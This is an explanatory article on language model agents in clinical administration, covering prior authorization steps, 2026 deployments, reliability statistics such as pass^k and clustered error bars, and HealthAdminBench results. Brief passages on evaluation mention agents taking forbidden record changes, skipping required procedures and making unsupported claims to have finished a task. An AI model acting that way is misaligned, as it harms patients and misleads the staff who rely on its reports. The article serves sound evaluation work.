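# Reliability and oversight of language model agents in clinical administration

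## What do language model agents do in clinical administration?

Clinical administration is the office work around medical care: booking appointments, checking insurance, getting approval for treatments, billing, disputing refused bills and keeping records accurate. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated office tasks for AI systems, estimates the cost of this work in the United States at more than $1 trillion a year. Much of the work is moving information between systems that do not share it, from a hospital's records to an insurer's website or a fax machine.

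Hospitals, clinics and health insurers have begun to hand parts of clinical administration to language model agents, which are AI systems that can operate software as well as answer questions. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) draws the important distinction between systems that suggest an action and systems that execute it. A clinician reads a suggestion and decides what to do, but a system that executes actions can send a request to an insurer or change a medication list without anyone approving that particular step.

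### The work and the systems it runs through

A care provider keeps its patients' charts, orders and messages in an electronic health record (EHR). Epic is the largest American EHR vendor. The payer is the insurer or public program that pays for the care. It reviews whether requested care meets its coverage rules, a process called utilization management. For many scans, drugs, operations and devices, the provider needs the payer's approval, called prior authorization, before going ahead. Hospitals have their own staff for these reviews, including physician advisors, who are doctors that check whether a patient's care meets the payer's criteria and argue the case when the payer disagrees.

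After providing care, the provider sends the payer a bill, called a claim. If the payer denies it, someone in the billing office reads the denial code and decides whether to write off the money, correct and resubmit the claim, or file an appeal with supporting records before the deadline. In care management, a more loosely defined category, nurses and coordinators follow patients with long-term or complicated conditions, arrange what they need after a hospital stay, and contact them between visits.

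Bedi and colleagues watched administrative staff for more than 100 hours before designing the simulated office in their 2026 benchmark. The office has an EHR modeled on Epic, two payer portals (the websites where providers file requests) and a fax service. Agents deployed in real offices will probably have to handle faxes too.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text or images and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. On each turn, the model receives its goal and the current state of the software it is operating, and replies with a tool call, such as a request to search a record or click a button. The harness carries out the request and sends back the result. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a step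 limit.

On each turn, the harness in HealthAdminBench sends the model the objective, the current web address, the step number, the recent actions and a view of the page. The model must return its reasoning, one action, and a short note of any new facts worth keeping, such as a member number or a diagnosis code. If the model keeps repeating an action, the harness inserts a warning.

The notes matter because the agent never sees the software's full state at once. In Bedi and colleagues' formal description, the software at step t has a full state s_t, which covers every open page and the status of every form. The agent sees only part of this state, o_t = O(s_t), and picks an action a_t, which moves the software to a new state, s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). A policy number that appeared on the third page may be out of view by the thirtieth, and unless the agent wrote it down, it has to go back and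 look.

Definitions of "agent" vary. Halamka and Cerrato, in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*, say that agents act on the outputs of language models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, which covers 223 studies. They counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four features: a multi-step loop, calls to outside tools, memory across steps, or several modules with delegated roles. A program that only remembers earlier steps would therefore qualify. The narrower definition is the useful one for administration, because only a system that can carry out actions can send the wrong form to an insurer.

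An agent can get into records and portals through interfaces built for programs or through the on-screen interface that people use. The standard format for program access to health records is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It divides a chart into typed pieces, such as a patient, a condition, or an insurance coverage, each with named fields, so software can ask for a patient's diagnoses and get back a list of codes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a general standard through which outside software describes its tools to a model's harness and receives tool calls. An MCP server can offer the model a tool that fetches FHIR data.

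An agent's access to clinical records can be limited by design. According to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*, OpenAI's product for hospitals connects to Epic records and nine public sources, including federal coverage policies. Analysts at Galen Growth interpret the Epic connection as read-only FHIR access through the standard route open to any developer. An agent with that access could find the evidence for a prior authorization in a patient's chart but could not write anything back to it.

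Filing a request usually involves a payer's portal, and many older health care systems have no interface for programs. A computer-use agent works through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It receives a screenshot and returns an instruction, such as a left click at a given pixel position, and the harness performs the click and takes another screenshot. The agent can therefore use almost any software that a clerk can, but it has to work out where to click as well as what to do. Some systems also provide an accessibility tree, which is a text listing of the buttons and fields on a page. Agents in HealthAdminBench generally did better with this listing than with screenshots, but real portals seldom provide one as clean and stable as the benchmark's.

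### One prior authorization, step by step

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI of the lower spine for a patient with back pain. The information the insurer needs may already be in the chart, but someone still has to retrieve it and enter it in the insurer's portal, as OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) explains with its own MRI example. The steps below follow the general instructions that Bedi and colleagues gave their agents, but add the insurer's follow-up questions.

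1. Check coverage (reads only). The agent opens the referral in the EHR, finds the patient's plan, and enters the member number, name and date of birth on the payer's eligibility page. It needs to know whether the policy is active and whether this scan requires authorization in the first place.
2. Find the evidence (reads only). It collects the codes for the diagnosis and for the scan, then opens the notes that support the request. A payer may want proof that the patient tried conservative treatment, such as physiotherapy, before it will authorize imaging. The agent downloads these documents before it leaves the record.
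3. Fill in the payer's form (writes a draft). The form asks for the provider, the type of request, the patient, every diagnosis, every procedure and a written clinical reason. The agent can still correct any of it. It can also lose all of it by navigating back halfway through.
4. Attach the documents (writes a draft). A wrong file can still come off.
5. Submit (writes, and nobody can undo it). The payer now has the request and the attached records. The provider can send a correction or withdraw the request, but it cannot take back another patient's notes, or be sure that the correction will arrive before the decision. The portal returns a confirmation number.
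6. Answer questions (writes, and nobody can undo it). The payer may ask for another document, or for a peer-to-peer call in which the treating doctor makes the case to a doctor working for the payer. Each answer joins the file on which the payer decides.
7. Record the outcome (writes, reversible if someone notices). The agent goes back to the EHR, adds a note with the confirmation number and clears the case from the worklist. It has to return when the decision arrives, and record that too. Staff can amend a note and reopen a case, but clearing the case removes the thing that would have prompted them to look.

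These steps differ greatly in risk, and the riskiest are not necessarily those that involve the most sensitive data. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, proposes judging an agent by what damage it can do and whether anyone can reverse it. Reading a whole chart ranks low on that scale, and clicking "submit" ranks high. Under privacy rules, the order tends to be reversed, which is a reason to use both scales.

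Developers can have an agent prepare an action but stop before completing it. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) describes a test in which an agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records and drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver. The agent left the message unsent and the chart note unsigned so that a clinician could check them.

Mistakes in the seven steps can affect a patient's care, even though none of the steps involves diagnosis. For example, the American procedure code for an MRI of the lower spine without contrast dye is 72148, and the code for the same scan without and then with dye is 72158. An agent that enters 72158 instead of 72148 requests a different examination. The payer may refuse the request, and the patient then waits while somebody works out why and files again. Or the payer may approve it, and on the day of the appointment the hospital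 has approval for a scan that the doctor did not order.

An outdated record can also invalidate an order. In one HealthAdminBench task, an invented patient needs a pump for tube feeding. The chart contains the required record of a face-to-face evaluation, but the evaluation, from April 2025, is too old. Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, requires one no more than six months old at the time of the order. The agent should fax nothing, leave the order on the worklist and write a note saying that the doctor must see the patient again. If it faxes the papers and clears the order instead, it may make every click correctly, but the supplier has an invalid order, the patient has no pump, and the worklist shows nothing left to do. Bedi and colleagues count a task as complete only if every part of it is right because, they argue, even a small omission can invalidate a whole submission.

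### What is live, on trial or only announced in late 2026

Figures for AI in hospitals are a poor guide to agents because hospital AI also includes software that may take no action at all, such as tools that write up a doctor's conversation with a patient. *The deployment has already happened* (2026), a newsletter that draws on a list in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, reports that CommonSpirit Health runs about 250 AI tools across more than 150 hospitals. The Providence health system launched twelve Epic AI tools in April 2026, but neither figure is a count of agents.

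Phone calls are the clearest case of live use. *Beneath the waterline*, a blog post by the software vendor Healthmonix, reports that in December 2025 UC San Diego began using AI-led calls to prepare patients for colonoscopies, and that the system had completed more than 4,000 calls by May 2026. An agent on such a call speaks directly to the patient, without staff approving each sentence.

Physician advisors at AdventHealth, a large American hospital group, use ChatGPT for Healthcare in utilization management. OpenAI describes this as one of the earliest and most measurable uses there. Because the advisors operate the tool themselves, this use is closer to assistance than to an agent filing on its own. In January, Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) listed AdventHealth among eight institutions already rolling out the product, including HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai.

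Reports on AI tools inside the electronic health record (EHR) are mixed. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why digital health initiatives fail*, Danny Lee, chief medical informatics officer of Johns Hopkins Medicine, says autonomous AI tools in the EHR have "broadly underdelivered". He says that AI help with patient messages and automatic inbox sorting need so much oversight that they save little time, and that electronic prior authorization still takes significant manual work. EHR vendors nonetheless have a strong position. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, Bruce (2026) reported in late November that hospital technology chiefs are dropping AI products that patients ignored or that Epic's own features made redundant. Baptist Health, for example, dropped a virtual navigator.

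Computer-use agents are at an earlier stage. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released healthcare versions that run on its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna models and work through EHRs and payer portals by clicking and typing. Any healthcare team or developer can get them through OpenAI's products. OpenAI said it is also developing the technology with four organizations: CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna; the insurer Cigna Healthcare; and Abridge and Ambience, whose software writes clinical notes from recorded visits. Their work covers authorization requests, referrals, discharge planning and outreach between visits. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes this work as a test.

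Other plans are further off. Abridge (2026) announced in January that it would work with Availity, a network that connects providers with payers, with the goal of supporting the documentation and submission of prior authorizations during the patient's visit. Patients may also use their own agents. *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, expects these agents to start booking appointments and thinks health systems will have to block them or build their own.

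One survey suggests that many health systems are experimenting with AI but few have scaled it. Qventus, which sells AI software to hospitals, surveyed more than 60 senior technology leaders at medium and large health systems for its 2026 report. Qventus' *The AI pilot to payoff gap is widening* (2026) says that only 4% had reached scaled AI with measurable outcomes. The full report, Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), describes health systems as moving "from proof of concept to proof of value". The sample is small, and a low figure could help Qventus sell its products. The 4% covers AI in general, so the share of health systems with agents at scale is unlikely to be higher and may well be lower.

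AI use is much wider among doctors. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI, but that figure covers AI in general rather than agents specifically. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Aashima Gupta of Google Cloud blames unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity for organizations' difficulty in moving beyond pilots. In a survey by CHIME and Innovaccer, which is also a vendor, 73 health system leaders said they expect the front-runners to automate about 62% of administrative tasks by 2030 (Pennic, 2026, *Innovaccer-CHIME 2030 Survey Reveals AI Will Automate Nearly Two-Thirds of Administrative Work*).

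*The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems were still ruling out some uses of AI in October 2026. In *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, said that AI there does not diagnose, order or treat on its own. It may make strong recommendations and even prepare an order in advance, "but a clinician must click 'accept'".

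That rule covers orders but doesn't specify who, if anyone, must approve an agent's action before it submits a prior authorization or clears a case from a worklist. Some health systems expect their rules to loosen. Deepti Pandita, chief AI officer of UCI Health in California, told Qventus that governance there still keeps a human in the loop but may not in the future.

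## How is an agent's reliability measured?

In most branches of engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why this definition does not yet fit language model agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance every request and web page the agent will encounter. The conditions also change as the surrounding software, data and users do.

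Researchers break reliability into questions they can test: how often the agent succeeds, whether it succeeds every time it gets the same task, whether it still succeeds when somebody rewords the request or a piece of software fails, and how much damage it does when it fails. A single percentage usually measures only how often the agent succeeds.

### One success and repeated success

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt, averaged over attempts if the testers run several. Long tasks are hard to pass when one wrong field fails the whole task. Suppose an authorization takes thirteen steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all thirteen right is 0.95^13, or about 51%. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.6% of the time.

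Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives a useful warning but a poor forecast, because real steps are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) points out that an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. If mistakes are concentrated in a few bad runs, more runs finish without error than the multiplication predicts. But a long task can also raise the error rate of its later steps, for instance when an early mistake corrupts the agent's notes. Testers cannot safely calculate a task's success rate from its steps, so they have to measure it on whole tasks.

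Two other scores cover repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate five versions and keep one that works. Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is more useful for administration, because a clinic cannot submit an authorization five times and keep the best one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k with a simulated customer service test that compares the database at the end of each conversation with the state it should be in.

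The notations pass@k and pass^k are easy to mix up. Khanal and colleagues report an early τ-bench result in which the model GPT-4o scored 61% at pass@1 and 25% at "pass@8". The second figure must be pass^8, because pass@8 counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so it cannot be lower than pass@1.

Two hypothetical agents that both average an 80% success rate illustrate what pass^k adds. Agent A always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task.

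| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99% | 51% |

Each agent would fail about 200 of a thousand different cases, so pass^3 is no better than pass@1 for counting errors. However, pass^3 helps show whether the errors are concentrated in particular tasks. Staff can learn which tasks Agent A fails, perhaps every request to one payer, and do those themselves. Agent B could fail on any task, so somebody has to check all of its work.

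Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^3 between 51% and 80%, and real agents tend to fall between those extremes. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one model passed 15 of 32 test points in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. In a clinical example, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that doctors do in an electronic health record. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, scored 46% at pass@1 and 28% at pass^3. Its pass^3 would have been about 10% if it had been equally likely to solve every task, and 46% if it had always solved the same ones.

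Testers estimate pass^k by running each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counting the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. This equals C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

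Cubing the observed 80% instead of counting gives 51%. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, because lucky results raise the cubed estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. They also warn against averaging over tasks before applying the formula, which for Agent A would give 51% when the right answer is 80%.

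### Why repeated runs are not new cases

When an agent is run only once on each task, its score depends partly on chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve setups of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. If a vendor reports a two-point improvement from a single run, the difference may be due to chance alone.

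Repeating the runs helps, but it doesn't add new tasks. Twenty tasks run twenty times produce 400 results, which are easy to mistake for 400 independent pieces of evidence. If the twenty tasks happen to be easy, running them again will not reveal it.

Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score over M tasks, with N runs of each, as (τ² + q/N) / M, where τ² is the variance of the true success rate across tasks and q is the average variance of a single run. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs per task reduces only q/N. In their simulated example with twenty tasks and twenty runs of each, the average score was 48%. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. Accounting for the grouping of runs by task raised the standard error to 7.3 points and widened the interval to about 34% to 63%.

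The right interval depends on what the tester wants to know. More runs can make the estimate of the agent's performance on these twenty tasks as precise as the tester likes. But a hospital wants to know how the agent will do on next month's tasks, which requires testing it on more tasks. Those tasks must also resemble the hospital's own work, because more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repetition helps in one simple case, where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from zero to one. Running each task four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, and even unlimited runs remove only two thirds of it.

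The same problem arises when different tasks are related. Ten tasks may concern one patient, or forty may go through one payer's portal, and an agent that cannot read that portal will fail all forty. A clustered interval accounts for this. Miller starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for how results vary together within clusters. To calculate this term, the formula multiplies the two results' differences from the overall average for every pair within a cluster, adds up the products, and divides by the square of the number of results. If related tasks tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens, but if the tasks have nothing in common, the products roughly cancel. If the tasks in a cluster always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

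Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, mistakenly cites that factor as a result about repeated sampling of the same question. The simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, where the ratio was 2.9, is better evidence for repeated runs.

Another method is to resample whole clusters. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, had 255 test tasks in 88 patient groups. They drew groups at random with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much it varied. This keeps each patient's tasks together, but it needs a fair number of clusters. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, caution that an interval built from only two or three clusters mostly reflects how far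 apart those clusters' own rates are. Small tests are also a problem for the usual formulas, which assume that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against relying on that assumption with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Serious errors are often too rare to appear in a test. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 calls to patients and reviewers find no harmful error. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The result is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.1%. This is an example of the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate at roughly 3/n after n trials with no event. With an error rate of 0.1%, a service that makes 100,000 calls a year would make about 100 harmful errors annually.

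The rule also holds only if the calls are independent and reviewers would have noticed the harm. If the 3,000 calls were 30 to each of 100 test patients, and the outcome depended entirely on the patient, n would be 100 and the limit would be 3%.

### Safe success

Testers have to count an agent's omissions as well as its errors, because an agent that does nothing will never submit the wrong form. Zhan and colleagues define safe success as a correct answer, with every required change made to the record and no forbidden change. They count forbidden changes separately, as unsafe states. An agent that omits a required action fails the task, but the omission alone is not an unsafe state.

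In HealthAdminBench's tube-feeding task, the doctor's evaluation is out of date. An agent that faxes nothing and stops has avoided the wrong action, but it has not left the note asking for a new visit. The doctor may not find out that a new visit is needed, and the patient still has no pump. An agent might also complete the required action and then take a forbidden one, such as submitting a correct request a second time.

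Safeguards can prevent wrong actions but leave necessary ones undone. Zhan and colleagues tested a layer of software that checks an agent's tool calls. In one set of 732 tests with faulty tools, it cut one model's unsafe states from 12 to none in the 435 tests that required a record change, but the model's safe successes across the full set fell from 481 to 297. A vendor who reported only the unsafe states could truthfully claim a perfect safety record, so hospitals should ask for the number of safe successes too.

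Some testers also check how the agent reached its result. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), a test on software project records, counts state completion when the right records exist and nothing else has been damaged. Full success also requires the agent to follow the required procedure, take no prohibited action, make no unsupported claim to have finished, and report in a valid format. The procedure matters in administration because an agent might give the right information to the right caller without first verifying who was calling. Rabanser and colleagues would count a skipped identity check as a violation even when the caller turned out to be the account holder, since the next caller might not be. However, under a strict standard, a badly formatted report can fail an otherwise perfect task, so a failure rate alone doesn't show how much harm the failures would do.

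All of these scores depend on the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Accuracy was significantly better on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task confidently is scored as both inaccurate and overconfident.

### Where the 2026 proposals disagree

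Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest proposal. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and defined twelve measurements under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency covers whether the agent gets the same result each time, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. To measure the consistency of results, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeed on each task, p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.36. An agent that failed every run of every task would also score 1, because they deliberately measure reliability separately from accuracy.

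Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. It is measured separately for failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. The agent should succeed at 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%, and it should be more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. An agent that gives 70% for everything may match its average success rate, but nobody could use its ratings to decide which cases to check.

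The safety score is 1 minus the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of its violations. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three headings into an overall score and leave safety out, so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. But the safety score can still hide one, because it combines the frequency of violations with their severity. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so an agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4%. A hospital would want the number of violations at each level of severity.

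The measurements covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research. The overall reliability score improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models broke the rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. These results cover only two tests, and a language model judged the violations.

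High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be across repeated runs. An agent with a pass@1 of 99%, for example, must have a pass^3 of at least 97%. But accuracy on a fixed test does not measure how the agent handles reworded requests or failing software, or how serious its remaining errors are. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, though they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

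Milletarì and Kundu call their framework complementary to that of Rabanser and colleagues, but the two treat consistent failure differently. Milletarì and Kundu base their scores on success, so an agent that always fails gets a pass^k of zero, while Rabanser and colleagues would give it full marks for consistency. Pass^k seems the better headline figure for a hospital, because consistent failure is only useful if somebody has noticed it and sends the work elsewhere. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 tasks five times each, and by Milletarì and Kundu's statistics, the repeated runs cannot make up for the small number of tasks.

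Bellibatlu and colleagues object to relying on the pass-or-fail verdict, because an agent can fail a task five times by placing a different order each time. They compare the orders instead.

Researchers also disagree about whether to test one disturbance at a time. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, argues that disturbances interact, so an agent might cope with a reworded request or a failing tool but not with both. Gupta's "reliability surface" gives pass^k for every combination of rewording and tool failure, so it can show interactions that separate ratios like those of Rabanser and colleagues cannot. This requires many more runs, and Gupta's own test had only twenty tasks, two attempts at each and two older models. Rewording cut one model's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Rabanser and colleagues also found that wording matters. In their tests, most models handled tool failures and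 format changes well but differed considerably in how they coped with rewording.

Khanal and colleagues measured how performance changes with task length, giving partial credit. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person between five minutes and more than two hours. On software tasks, average credit fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, which is closer to administrative work, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Failure therefore depends heavily on the kind of work, as well as on its length.

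Bedi and colleagues chose all-or-nothing scoring for HealthAdminBench. Partial credit helps a developer find the step where an agent fails, but if an agent collects all the evidence, fills in the form and never submits it, the payer has no request to approve. The all-or-nothing score is therefore the relevant one for deciding whether an agent may work alone.

*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting separate results at three levels instead of a single score: what the model knows, how well the agent carries out tasks with several steps, and how it handles interruptions and handovers in a simulated workflow. Each result would be labelled with its level and could not be used to support claims at a higher one. Even a strong result in a simulated workflow would support claims only about the episodes tested. A hospital would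 have to study the agent in use before claiming that it saves staff time or keeps patients safe.

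## How often do agents complete administrative work in simulated tests?

Two simulations published in spring 2026 cover the work between hospitals and insurers in detail. The best agent completed 36% of the tasks in one and 28% in the other. In simpler simulations of appointment booking, agents completed more than 90% of the tasks. Those agents were built on older or smaller models, so better models cannot explain their higher scores. Most of the gap comes from differences in the tasks and in the tools the agents had.

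### A simulated billing office

HealthAdminBench, the simulated office that Bedi and colleagues released in April 2026, has 135 tasks spread over an EHR, two payer portals and a fax service. Sixty concern prior authorization, 60 concern denied claims and appeals, and 15 are orders for medical equipment such as feeding pumps. In an easy task, the agent must check whether a referral needs authorization and record the answer. In a hard one, it must identify a high-value denial, file an appeal with supporting documents and record what it found. Practicing administrators helped design the tasks, and billing experts reviewed a sample of 40 that included no equipment orders.

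The all-or-nothing scoring covers 1,698 subtasks, or about 13 per task. Software checks 1,177 of these against the final state of the four systems, for example by looking for the right diagnosis code in a form. The language model GPT-5.4, also one of the models tested, judges the other 521, such as triage notes and reasons for an appeal. On a sample of 60 of those, GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time, as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. Since an average task has about four subtasks judged this way, a debatable judgment will sometimes decide whether the whole task passes.

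Bedi and colleagues tested seven agents built on five models. They ran both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, a standard one they built and a "native" one, which is the computer-use software from the model's developer. Every agent worked from screenshots and received general guidance on navigating the portals.

| Agent | All tasks (135) | Prior authorization (60) | Denials and appeals (60) | Equipment orders (15) |
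|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, native harness | 36.3% | 38.3% | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4, native harness | 26.7% | 26.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.6% | 18.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard harness | 14.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, standard harness | 5.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

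The best agent completed 49 of the 135 tasks. Equipment orders were the easiest for the two leading agents, probably because most of them follow a fixed routine of downloading documents, faxing them and recording the result. There were only 15 of these tasks, however, so the 73.3% success rate represents 11 successes. No agent completed more than a quarter of the denials and appeals. These tasks require the agent to decide whether a denial is worth fighting before it fills in any form, and 72% of them include at least one subtask that calls for clinical reasoning, compared with 7% of equipment orders.

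Opus completed the most tasks, but GPT-5.4 in its native harness passed more subtasks (82.8%, against 78.4% for Opus). GPT-5.4 completed 26.7% of tasks, which is more than its subtask score would suggest. If every task had the average 12.6 subtasks and errors were independent, it would complete about 0.828^12.6, or 9%, of tasks. Part of the difference is that tasks vary in length and short ones are easier to finish. Errors also cluster, because an agent that never downloads a document cannot attach or send it.

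The two native agents, Opus and GPT-5.4, worked on the same tasks, so differences in task length don't affect the comparison between them. Opus failed more subtasks than GPT-5.4 but completed 13 more tasks, because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. It failed roughly four subtasks per failed task, compared with three for GPT-5.4. A hospital that chose between them by subtask score would therefore have picked GPT-5.4, even though it completed fewer tasks.

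### Where the runs went wrong

Bedi and colleagues read through runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and found three patterns behind most of the errors, with similar patterns in other models. First, a payer's form sometimes asked for something that nothing earlier in the task had mentioned. A person would go back to the chart for it, but agents rarely did, and they often used up their steps without recovering. Second, agents avoided downloading and uploading files, even though the harness allowed both. Third, they often failed to note details that a later form required.

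Stanford Medicine's *The 1 trillion problem AI still can't yet solve* (2026) likewise describes moving documents between systems as a major source of failure across models. Scores by subtask type suggest that the harness contributed substantially to these failures. In the standard harness, the five agents passed between 44% and 69% of the subtasks that involved documents, while the two native agents passed 92% and 94%.

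The native agents scored about 96% on finding information but did worse on subtasks that close a case, such as submitting the form or choosing what to do with a denial. Opus passed 71% of these and GPT-5.4 passed 66%. On clinical reasoning, which includes noticing that a diagnosis does not match the requested procedure, Opus scored 61% and GPT-5.4 scored 77%. An office that relied on either agent would therefore have needed someone to check its decisions more than its data entry.

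### What the harness and training change

Claude Opus 4.6's task success rate rose from 14.8% in the standard harness to 36.3% in its native one. GPT-5.4's rose almost as much, from 5.9% to 26.7%. On equipment orders, Opus went from no successes to 11 out of 15. An agent's performance is therefore hard to predict from the model's name alone, and a buyer needs results for the whole product.

The comparison does not show which part of the native harness helped, because the two kinds of harness differ in several ways, including the actions they offer and how they manage the loop. A more controlled method is to keep the task, model, instructions, tools and budget the same and change only the support around the agent. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) does this with all 135 HealthAdminBench tasks, adding features such as progress tracking and a check before submission.

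Completion rates also depend on the form of the agent's input. When Bedi and colleagues gave Opus the benchmark's accessibility tree, a structured listing of page elements, along with the portal guidance, it completed 51.9% of tasks in the standard harness. That is well above its native score from screenshots, though few real portals offer such a clean listing.

The researchers also wrote step-by-step instructions for each task to check that an agent could complete it. They left runs with these instructions out of the main results because a real office is unlikely to have them. According to a HealthAdminBench leaderboard kept by Steel (2026), agents in the standard harness scored above 90% with the instructions. If so, the models could already operate the software, and most of the difficulty was in working out what each case required.

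Training on the benchmark's own tasks also had a large effect. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open model, on recorded runs of 100 tasks made with the step-by-step instructions, then tested it on the remaining 35 tasks without them. It completed 14 (40%), up from six (17%) before training. Claude Opus 4.6, with no such training, completed nine. The improvement over the untrained Qwen is statistically clear (95% interval about 9 to 37 percentage points), but the lead over Opus is not (about −3 to 31 points). All 35 tasks used the same four systems as the training tasks, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those screens. The experiment did not test whether the training carries over to a portal the model has never seen.

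### Authorization, payer review and care management

*χ-Bench*, also written CHI-Bench (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), gives agents 87 tools to operate a simulation of 20 health care apps, so they don't have to read a screen. Its 75 tasks are split evenly among prior authorization, utilization management and care management. In prior authorization, the agent works for the provider. In utilization management, it takes requests through the payer's stages of review. In care management, it acts as a nurse who reads a patient's chart, contacts the patient and writes a care plan.

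The agent has to find the relevant rules in a handbook of 1,290 documents, written with clinicians and operations leaders at Johns Hopkins Medicine. Some steps are conversations, such as a call to a simulated patient or a discussion between the treating doctor and the payer's doctor. The agent cannot edit or retry a step after submitting it or passing it on. People who did the same tasks on screen needed 21 steps on average and never more than 40.

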